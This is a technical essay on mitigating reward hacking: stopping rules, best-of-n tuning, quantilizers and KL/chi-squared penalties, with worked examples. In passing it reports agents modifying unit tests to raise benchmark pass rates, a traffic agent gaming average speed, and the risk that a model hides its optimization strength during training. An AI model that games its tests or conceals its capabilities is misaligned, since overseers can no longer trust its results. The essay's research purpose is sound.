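The main objection to the rule is that it needs $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues generated both reward functions themselves, so they could calculate this angle, but real designers don't have the true utility to compare with the proxy. If they choose a $\theta$ that is too small, the result can be as bad as optimizing the proxy completely.

The best reply is that a rough bound may be enough if it errs on the large side. Suppose a system chooses among a million answers to one question and starts with all of them equally likely. Their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the proxy matches the true value of every answer except one, which is worthless but scores 1. The angle between the proxy and true utility is then only about 0.22°, yet fully optimizing the proxy makes the system give the worthless answer every time. The table shows the results of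 steepest ascent when the designers apply the stopping rule with different values of $\theta$.

| Assumed $\theta$ | Average true utility at the stopping point |
|---|---|
| 45° | 0.66 |
| 20° | 0.75 |
| 5° | 0.84 |
| 0.22° (the actual angle) | 0.89 |
| 0.01° | 0 |

The starting policy is worth 0.45, so the designers still make a real gain even with a $\theta$ of 45°. They lose 0.05 if they overestimate the angle about twentyfold, but they lose everything if they underestimate it by a similar factor.

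The designers still need a reason to believe the bound. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the reward-learning method and the amount of training data, or from expert judgments of true utility. But a sample of rated answers could easily miss the one worthless answer, and the designers might then choose a $\theta$ close to zero.

The rule is also hard to apply to large systems because it requires the distance between policies. Running a policy many times gives an estimate of how often it takes each action, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation and that the estimate may be noisy. Even in their small environments, they couldn't follow the steepest path exactly, so they approximated it with their two ways of varying optimization strength.

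### Goldilocks' law

Without any bound on the proxy's error, it's still possible to prove something about very weak optimization. Marklund and colleagues do this with Goldilocks' law. Their baseline, $P_0$, makes all the best uninformed policies equally likely. The agent then chooses the probabilities $P$ that maximize

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy score}) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. At zero pressure the agent keeps the baseline, and as $\lambda$ grows it gives more weight to whichever baseline policies score well on the proxy.

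Under the law, an agent with an almost uninformative proxy can still beat this baseline on average at some positive $\lambda$, as long as some baseline policies may turn out better than others. The proof has three steps:

1. Build a proxy by multiplying true utility by a small number $k$ and adding random noise that has nothing to do with true utility. A smaller $k$ makes the proxy less informative.
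2. Apply the usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes each policy's probability proportional to its baseline probability times $e^{\lambda \times \text{proxy score}}$.
3. Calculate how fast average true utility changes as $\lambda$ rises from zero. The rate is $k$ times the average variance of true utility among the baseline policies, which is positive, so some small amount of pressure must help.

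The gain can be tiny. Suppose there are two baseline policies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and nobody knows which is which, so the baseline is worth 0.5 on average. If $k$ is 0.1 and the noise has a variance of 1, a pressure of 0.1 raises the average to about 0.5025. Marklund and colleagues write that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes", but the theorem guarantees only that the outcome is better than the baseline, not how much better.

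The law also doesn't cover every proxy. A proxy that is the exact negative of true utility contains complete information about what the designers want, but any amount of optimization for it does harm. But the calculation in the third step extends to other proxies. Weak optimization helps whenever the proxy and true utility covary positively, on average, among the baseline policies. This resembles the condition in Karwowski and colleagues' geometry that the angle be less than 90°.

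The proof describes only the slope at zero pressure, so it doesn't show how much pressure can be added before the improvement stops. The information bound covers only full maximization, so designers can't use either result to find the best level in between. Marklund and colleagues name early stopping as one practical way to limit optimization, but their theorem concerns a KL penalty.

### Choosing how many answers to sample

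Designers can find the peak if they're able to measure true utility for some outputs. In best-of-n sampling, this means choosing $n$. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out the best choice by replacing each answer's proxy score with its percentile $u$, a number from 0 to 1 that gives its rank among the reference policy's answers. Let $r(u)$ be the average true utility of answers at percentile $u$. Picking the best of $n$ answers then gives an average true utility of

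$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $nu^{n-1}$ puts more and more of the weight near $u = 1$, where the proxy's highest-scoring answers are. At a peak, a slight change in $n$ makes no difference to the average, so the best $n$ satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

For example, suppose an answer's true utility equals its percentile by proxy score, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. A single answer has an average utility of 0.45. The selected answer's average utility peaks at 0.62 with four answers and falls to 0.07 with 50. The best $n$ is 9 or 10 if only the top 1% are worthless, and about 100 if only the top 0.01% are. Making the faulty answers a hundred times rarer therefore raises the best $n$ only about tenfold.

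Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would make the best $n$ easy to find. They claim that if the true reward is bounded and never negative, its average either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but they say the average may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

The claim is too broad. Suppose answers are worth 1 if they lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and nothing otherwise. The chosen answer's average value is 0.40 with one answer, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and 0.63 with 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Results for the riddle in Gao and colleagues' experiments followed a similar course. For best-of-n, the claim does hold if $r(u)$ changes direction at most once. Otherwise, designers who stop at the first peak may miss a better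 one.

Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding $n$ in practice. It solves the equation numerically, using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. Designers need the true scores only once, so they could use a judge that is too expensive to run on every answer.

They tested this approach by training small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with 25% label noise. Each reward model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the gold reward rose and then fell, they could find the $n$ at which it peaked. When optimizing the proxy lowered the gold reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimize at all.

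The gold model made true scores easy to obtain. Designers who rely on human ratings have a harder task, because the answers that matter most are rare. Among 1,000 randomly chosen answers, only one on average is in the top 0.1% by proxy score, but best-of-1,000 picks an answer from that group 63% of the time. Having people rate randomly chosen answers would therefore provide little evidence about whether $n$ = 1,000 is safe. It would be better to have them rate mostly answers with high proxy scores.

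A method called caution may also remove the need to choose $n$. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems keeps improving as $n$ grows, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rises and then falls. Caution applies pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of assuming the worst about options for which there is little evidence. Because this changes which answer the system selects, caution corrects the proxy's scores rather than stopping early.

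### Sudden drops in true reward

Occasional measurements of true utility work best if it changes gradually, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that it sometimes collapses suddenly. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They trained agents of different sizes, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. True utility dropped with five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped suddenly as the agents' behaviour changed.

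One of the sudden drops happened on a simulated motorway, where cars joined from a slip road. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example, average speed was the proxy for short commutes. Smaller agents merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway could then drive faster, so average speed went up, but the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. Watching only the smaller agents would have given little warning of this.

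Longer training can have the same effect as a larger model. In Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, proxy and true reward rose together at first, but further training lowered true reward, so stopping early would have helped.

A designer can't tell when to stop from the proxy score alone. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agents finer control over acceleration, the proxy score stayed roughly constant while true reward fell. A designer who had set a maximum proxy score as a safety limit would not have noticed the fall. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of a similar problem with language models, in which agents modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results. If an agent can change the tests, a rising pass rate doesn't show that its code is getting better.

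More capable agents sometimes did better, however. With another Riverraid proxy, which rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, larger agents typically survived longer and earned more points in the actual game. A fixed limit on model size would have prevented that improvement.

The rule from Karwowski and colleagues could in principle catch a sudden change, because its test applies to any two policies, however much they differ. If the new policy behaves very differently but scores only slightly higher on the proxy, the designers should keep the old one. Pan and colleagues propose a related check, meant to detect abnormal behavior in a new policy by using a trusted policy with moderate performance as the starting point. Both checks rely on the old policy for evidence about what is safe, because the proxy score doesn't provide it.

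## Choosing at random among good, ordinary actions

An agent can satisfice, which means accepting any action whose proxy score is above a threshold instead of seeking the highest score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It scores answers for harmlessness with a reward model whose scores run from −36 to 0, and argues that an answer above about −12 is usually good enough. It suggests estimating the threshold from GPT-4's comparisons of answers, or from human feedback.

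But a threshold excludes only low scores. In the two-attribute example, where the proxy is $s_1$ and the designers want a high $s_1 + s_2$, a satisficer with a threshold of zero accepts both the best state, (0, 0), and (0.693, −10). The rule doesn't determine which one it picks. Extreme actions can be the easiest way to satisfice, since a plan that far exceeds the threshold is less likely to miss it by accident. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to meet the threshold.

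### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented a more precise rule, the quantilizer, at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as starting from a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution. With $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer.

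MIRI's example of a dangerous maximizer is a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Here is what a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would do in a made-up version with four plans:

| Plan | Expected profit | Trusted probability | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 5% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Research companies and buy shares | 8% | 39.5% | 50% | 0 |
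| Use an unusual but honest strategy | 12% | 0.4999% | 49.99% | 0 |
| Crash the market and profit from the fall | 900% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |

The two most profitable plans make up only half of the top 1%, and buying shares makes up the rest. The quantilizer multiplies the probability that each plan contributes to that 1% by 100. A trusted trader would crash the market once in a million decisions, the quantilizer once in 10,000, and the maximizer every time.

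This works for any action. Let $D(a)$ be the trusted probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. An action above the cutoff gets $D(a)/q$, an action below it gets nothing, and an action on the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, which is at most $D(a)/q$. So the density ratio never exceeds $1/q$. If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

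Expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why the proxy misses the harm.

### Why not some other random rule

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best response when all the designers know about the harm is that its average under the trusted distribution $D$ is at most $k$. For any policy, let $a$ be the action whose probability it raises by the largest factor, $r$. As far as the designers know, all the harm could come from $a$. The harm of $a$ could then be $k/D(a)$, which averages $k$ under the trusted distribution and $rk$ under the new policy. For a given $k$, the worst case therefore depends only on the largest density ratio, $r$.

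So designers should choose the largest ratio they can accept, say $1/q$, and maximize the proxy score within that cap. To do this, they raise the probability of the highest-scoring action until its ratio reaches the cap, then do the same for the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. The result is the $q$-quantilizer. A comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* calls this theorem, rather than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, the important part of Taylor's work. A KL penalty also keeps a policy close to a safe one, but it limits an average and doesn't cap the ratio for any single action.

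Best-of-n sampling can make an action at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because it can pick the action only if it turns up among the n draws. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ have the same limit of 100 times, but the quantilizer's choice averages the 99.5th percentile by proxy score, compared with about the 99th for best-of-100.

### Setting q from the proxy's error

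Designers still have to choose $q$. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal is sometimes false, but leaves open how an agent could adapt its threshold over time. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes calculating how much to optimize from a bound on the proxy's average error over ordinary behaviour.

To see how this works, suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the trusted distribution, and the proxy overestimates true utility by at most $k$ on average. A quantilizer's average proxy score is $1 - q/2$, so its true utility is at least

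$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{k}{q}$$

This is highest at $q = \sqrt{2k}$, as long as $k$ is below 0.5.

| Average error, $k$ | Best $q$ | Guaranteed true utility | Guarantee from imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.986 | 0.4999 |

Designers can measure an average error, so a bound on it is more practical than a bound on the angle between the proxy and true utility. Suppose people check 100,000 answers from the trusted policy and find that the reward model overrates none of them. The designers can then be 95% confident that it overrates fewer than 3 in 100,000. If no error is larger than 1, they can set $k$ to 0.00003 and $q$ to about 0.0077, with a guarantee of 0.992. Such a test could easily miss the one-in-a-million worthless answer from the earlier example, but the quantilizer would give that answer at most once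 in about 7,700 answers.

The guarantee fails if the real error exceeds the assumed bound. Designers who assume an error of 0.0001 when it is really 0.01 will choose a $q$ of 0.014, and their true utility could be as low as 0.29, which is worse than imitation. Bounds from theory are safer but can be very loose. *Soft optimization* mentions a bound of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose real error is about 1.8%. In the formula above, a bound nine times too high makes $q$ three times too large.

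The proposal uses a more elaborate bound than average error. It represents the proxy as a probability distribution over possible utility functions, and selects the policy with the best worst case among all utility functions that fit ordinary behaviour well enough. The solution is sometimes exactly a quantilizer, and sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too noisy to trust. One commenter objected that almost any way of restraining a policy, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem of this kind. That seems mathematically right to me.

 

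The choice between methods then depends on which assumption about errors fits real proxies. One advantage of the average-error assumption is that designers can test it.

### What the trusted distribution has to provide

The guarantee is relative, so a quantilizer is only as safe as the behaviour it starts from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. But if as many as 5% of ordinary answers are worthless and the proxy ranks them highest, a quantilizer with $q$ of 0.05 or less gives only worthless answers.

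The obvious source of ordinary actions is a model of human behaviour. A uniform distribution over everything the system could do is much worse, because it makes strange actions as likely as ordinary ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses decision rules that include quantilizing from a uniform distribution, and argues that rules of this general kind tend, for most goals, to favour options that keep more outcomes within reach.

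Useful actions also have to be common enough for a quantilizer to pick them. If people would think of the plan that solves a problem only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks it at most once in ten million. Picking it reliably would require a $q$ of about one in a billion, and the cap would then allow a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain. *Soft optimization* says a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ is about as capable as the best of a thousand people, but cautions against relying too much on this rough comparison.

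This makes it tempting to lower $q$. *Embedded Agency* describes $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". The average proxy score rises as $q$ falls, but if the top 0.1% of answers by proxy score are worthless, then so are a tenth of the quantilizer's answers at $q = 0.01$, half at 0.002 and all of them at 0.001.

A quantilizer, like a satisficer, could hand its work to a maximizer. MIRI replies that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because delegating to a maximizer would be a bizarre action under the trusted distribution. If people would build a dangerous maximizer once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would do so at most once in 10,000, because the cap limits the increase to a factor of 100. But if the distribution is based on software engineers, launching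 powerful optimizers might be an ordinary action. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds another agent.

### When ordinary actions do both good and harm

The proof assumes that the proxy can miss harms but not benefits. Real actions can also do good that the proxy leaves out, and Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. When a person takes such actions, the benefits and harms might cancel out on average, but a quantilizer could multiply the harms and lose the benefits.

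Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this matters. He writes true utility as the proxy plus an implicit reward, which covers everything the designers left unstated. Human demonstrations supply the trusted distribution, and the implicit reward averages at least $-k$ on them. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on what else the designers know:

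| Limits on the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It has an upper limit | Quantilization |
| It has only a lower limit | Complete optimization or imitation |
| It has no limits | Imitation |

With an upper limit of $c$, a quantilizer's average implicit reward is at least

$$-\frac{k}{q} - \left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)c$$

Taylor's original case has $c = 0$, but even a small $c$ weakens the guarantee considerably. With $q = 0.01$, $k = 0$ and $c = 0.1$, the implicit reward could average −9.9 even though the proxy is right on average for ordinary behaviour. This could happen if a few actions are terrible and all the others are slightly better than their proxy scores indicate.

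If hidden value has no upper limit, the actions a quantilizer never takes could have enough of it to offset the worst possible harm in every action it does take, and the demonstrations would still look adequate on average. If harm is limited, complete optimization can lose no more than that limit, and it at least gets the highest proxy score. If harm is also unlimited, any departure from the demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad.

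For a narrow task, it may be reasonable to assume that $c$ is close to zero. A person who books a flight is unlikely to do much unintended good along the way. The assumption is harder to defend for an agent that makes decisions with large and lasting consequences.

### Many small choices

The cap of $1/q$ applies to a single choice. A system that quantilizes ten steps in a row with $q = 0.1$ can make each step ten times as likely as usual, and so a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. A language model that picks every word from the better half of its distribution could make a given 100-word answer about $10^{30}$ times as likely.

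If the harm of a sequence is the sum of separate harms from each step, the total expected harm rises by a factor of at most $1/q$, because each step's expected harm does. But steps that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. For example, suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, with even odds under the trusted distribution. A computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Although no single trade is unusual, a rule that at most doubles the probability of each trade can still produce any program of that length.

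One reply is to quantilize whole plans. In a small game that shows the difference, the system chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. The trusted policy picks both uniformly at random, and the proxy is their sum.

| Method | Average proxy score | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 1 | 1 |
| Pick each number from its top eighth | 1.875 | 64 |
| Pick a pair from the top eighth of pairs | 1.667 | 8 |
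| Pick a pair from the top sixty-fourth of pairs | 1.882 | 64 |

Quantilizing pairs restores the cap, and at an equal cap it scores slightly higher than quantilizing each number. But it leaves little room for improvement in long plans. With ten numbers and $q = 0.01$ for the whole list, each number averages only about 0.74. Picking each number from its top tenth raises the average to 0.95, but it also raises the cap to ten billion.

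A system also has to react to events, so it can't draw a complete list of actions at the start. *Soft optimization* suggests drawing the first action with the probability it has in the quantilized distribution over whole plans, then drawing the next given the first, and so on. This gives the same result as choosing the whole plan at once. A commenter doubted that designers could often calculate these probabilities exactly. The author replied that sampling methods might correct an approximation, but that he or she hadn't yet worked on this.

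*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time, so the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. But it assumes that the unknown harm is a penalty added to the reward at each step, which doesn't cover the trading example unless the state includes the record of past trades.

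### Tests on games, language models and robots

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a car had to climb a hill to a finish line, and the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, the proxy rewarded a one-legged hopping robot for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game where the proxy was the ordinary score, but the designers didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers, which scores points indefinitely.

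Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate the top fraction of human demonstrations, ranked by proxy score. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The maximizer exploited the proxy in all three tasks: the car stayed on the hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in each task.

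The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. For the hopping robot, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was substantially better than imitation, but larger values of $q$ brought little improvement. In the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too favourable. Pinball was also the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee, because the hidden penalty there could never be positive.

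Carey points out that a network trained on a sample of demonstrations only approximates the real quantilizer. The samples may have been too small. A $q$ of 0.01 leaves about four of the 380 pinball games to imitate, compared with 38 of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations.

With a language model, sampling avoids that problem. The system can draw many answers and pick one at random from the best few, as the comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests. If it draws 1,000 and picks from the top 10, an answer with trusted probability $D(a)$ appears $1{,}000\,D(a)$ times on average, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. The answer's overall chance of being picked is therefore at most $100\,D(a)$, the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. Smaller values of $q$ require drawing more answers, so very small values are impractical.

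Training a model to quantilize without all this sampling is harder, and a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter calls it "an open problem". *Soft optimization* suggests a training objective that rewards scores above the cutoff and penalizes departures from the trusted distribution. It also warns that a model could learn to look like a weaker optimizer during training than it really is.

Experiments so far have mostly used soft best-of-n, a method related to quantilizing that draws n candidates and favours high-scoring ones without always choosing the highest. Khalaf and colleagues found that this general kind of hedging reduces reward hacking in language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, with 75 candidates per choice. No single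 setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit "modest".

Taylor's guarantee doesn't conflict with that result. Any rule that selects from 75 draws can make an action at most 75 times as likely, so this cap already applied to both the soft rule and ordinary best-of-n. The cap protects strongly against a one-in-a-million action but does little about a mistake that the original policy makes once in every hundred tries.

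## Penalising distance from trusted behaviour

Unlike a quantilizer, which caps how much more likely any action can become, a penalty on distance from the reference policy lets the system move any distance as long as the proxy score rises by more than the penalty. How well the penalty protects the designers depends largely on how they measure distance.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

DPO relies on an exact formula for the policy that maximizes the usual RLHF objective, the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence:

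$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the proxy's score for answer $a$, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other policy does better, we can rearrange the objective. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term lowers the total unless $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, because the KL divergence between different policies is always positive.

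The exponential in the formula makes the penalty's effect sensitive to β. Suppose the reference policy gives one worthless answer once in a million times, and the proxy scores that answer 1 and all others 0. With β at 0.2, the best policy gives the worthless answer 0.015% of the time. This rises to 2.2% with β at 0.1 and 99.8% with β at 0.05.

KL divergence also barely registers a rare action that becomes merely uncommon. If a policy raises the worthless answer's probability from one in a million to 1%, and scales down all the others to make room, the divergence is

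$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus one. For the same change, it is about 100. If the proxy scores the worthless answer 1,000 instead of 1, the change raises the average proxy reward by 10. A KL penalty outweighs that gain only if β is above about 120, while a chi-squared penalty outweighs it if β is above 0.1.

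### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when a policy can raise its proxy score without limit while staying close to the reference policy. They write the proxy as true utility plus an error and examine the distributions of both under the reference policy. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, as with a power law. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution.

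Their first theorem covers any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average. It shows that some new distribution has an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original as small as we like. The proof constructs this distribution by making very high scores slightly more common. In the table below, the new policy scores above $t$ with probability $10/t$, which raises the average by at least about 10. Under the reference policy, that probability is either $1/t^3$ (a power law) or $e^{-t}$ (an exponential).

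| $t$ | Chance of scoring above $t$ after the change | KL divergence, exponential | KL divergence, power law | Chi-squared divergence, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 10 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

With the power law, the policy can get the same gain from rarer and more extreme scores, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. With the exponential, extreme scores are so unlikely to begin with that the divergence stays near 10.

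Kwa and colleagues also prove that a small KL divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. If true utility is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies with almost no KL divergence have arbitrarily high proxy reward but hardly more true utility than the reference policy. This holds even if the error depends on true utility. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since these policies needn't leave the designers worse off. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

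The opposite theorem does assume independence. If true utility and the error are independent and both are light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows why. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ splits into one factor for true utility and another for the error, so an independent error has no effect on which levels of true utility the policy favours. For example, if true utility is normal with a variance of 1, its average rises by $1/\beta$ however large an independent normal error is. (Strictly, the tails have to be thinner than exponential, because otherwise there is no best policy once β is small enough.)

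Independence is hard to replace with a weaker assumption. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normal with a variance of 1. The proxy is exact except where true utility lies between −1 and 1, and there it has a normal error with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility, yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true utility of the top-scoring answers tends to 0. The correct limit is 1, because better answers within the range need smaller errors to score highly, but stricter selection stops helping in either case.

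### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to normal. The larger model's scores were ambiguous for random tokens but close to normal for 16,000 texts written by a chat model.

Random sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for texts that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, the same as picking the best of about 1.7 million answers, and would gain only 0.026 points.

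These tests suggest that heavy tails aren't the main problem with current reward models, although they cover only two models and measure the tails of the reward rather than of its error. But Gao and colleagues found that gold reward still falls under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors in reward models are not independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem doesn't apply. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

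Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can introduce a new error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward would penalise a trading system no more for an enormous loss than for a large one.

### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't need independence. They require only that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces, the same condition as in their definition of reward hacking. Let $T$ be true reward and $P$ the proxy, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proof goes as follows:

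1. Split the proxy into a correlated part and an error: $P = rT + E$. Under the reference policy, the error $E$ averages zero, has a variance of $1-r^2$ and is uncorrelated with $T$.
2. Under a new policy, the error may no longer average zero. Its new average is the sum, over all states and actions, of $E$ times the change in how often the policy takes that action in that state.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Applied here, it shows that the error's new average is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' frequencies.
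4. Subtract this worst case from the proxy's gain, and divide by $r$.

The result, in standard deviations, is

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The bound holds for any new policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does. Designers can therefore maximize the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the bound's right-hand side is positive, the new policy is better than the reference policy, so it is not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

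The earlier example with a million equally likely answers shows that the bound can be exact. True values were spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the proxy was wrong only about one worthless answer, which it scored 1. A policy that always gives that answer has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. The bound allows a fall of up to 1.73 standard deviations, which is exactly the fall from 0.45 to 0. A policy that picks evenly from the top 1% has a divergence of 99, and its average true utility is 0.895, compared with the bound's guaranteed minimum of 0.886.

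The right-hand side is positive when the proxy's gain divided by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This is the test in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, with $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as the distance moved and $r$ as the cosine of the angle between proxy and true utility. The new version has the advantage that designers can estimate a correlation from ratings of ordinary behaviour.

But if a sample of ordinary answers missed the worthless one, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. Designers therefore need a cautious estimate, such as the limit of 3 errors in 100,000 from the quantilizer example. With that assumption, the guarantee for the top 1% falls from 0.886 to about 0.84, which is still much better than the reference policy's 0.45.

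Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the bound is weaker than it needs to be. They calculate the worst case over all true rewards that have the given correlation with the proxy. If $g$ is the proxy's gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the sharper bound guarantees a true gain of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the earlier bound. At a divergence of 2, the guarantees are 0.20 and 0.19. Both bounds reach zero at about 2.8, and in general they are positive for exactly the same policies. The sharper bound therefore doesn't prove any additional policy safe, but it can lead designers to choose a better one.

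Liu and colleagues report that their method gives better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in several simulated environments. This is partly to be expected, because Liu and colleagues' method maximizes the worst case. They also report higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

### Comparing states rather than actions

RLHF penalises a model for acting differently from a reference policy in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often each situation and action occur, because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of a patient with diabetes, the proxy includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

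Penalties on actions provably can't give a general guarantee. For KL, chi-squared and every similar divergence, at any penalty strength, there is some environment where a policy improves the penalised objective but lowers true reward.

Their proof uses an agent that can move from a good state to a bad one and never return. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance of making this move at each step and the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004 nats. But if each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the share of weighted time spent in the bad state rises from a half to about two-thirds.

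The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt. They differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its earlier choices affect the situations it meets later.

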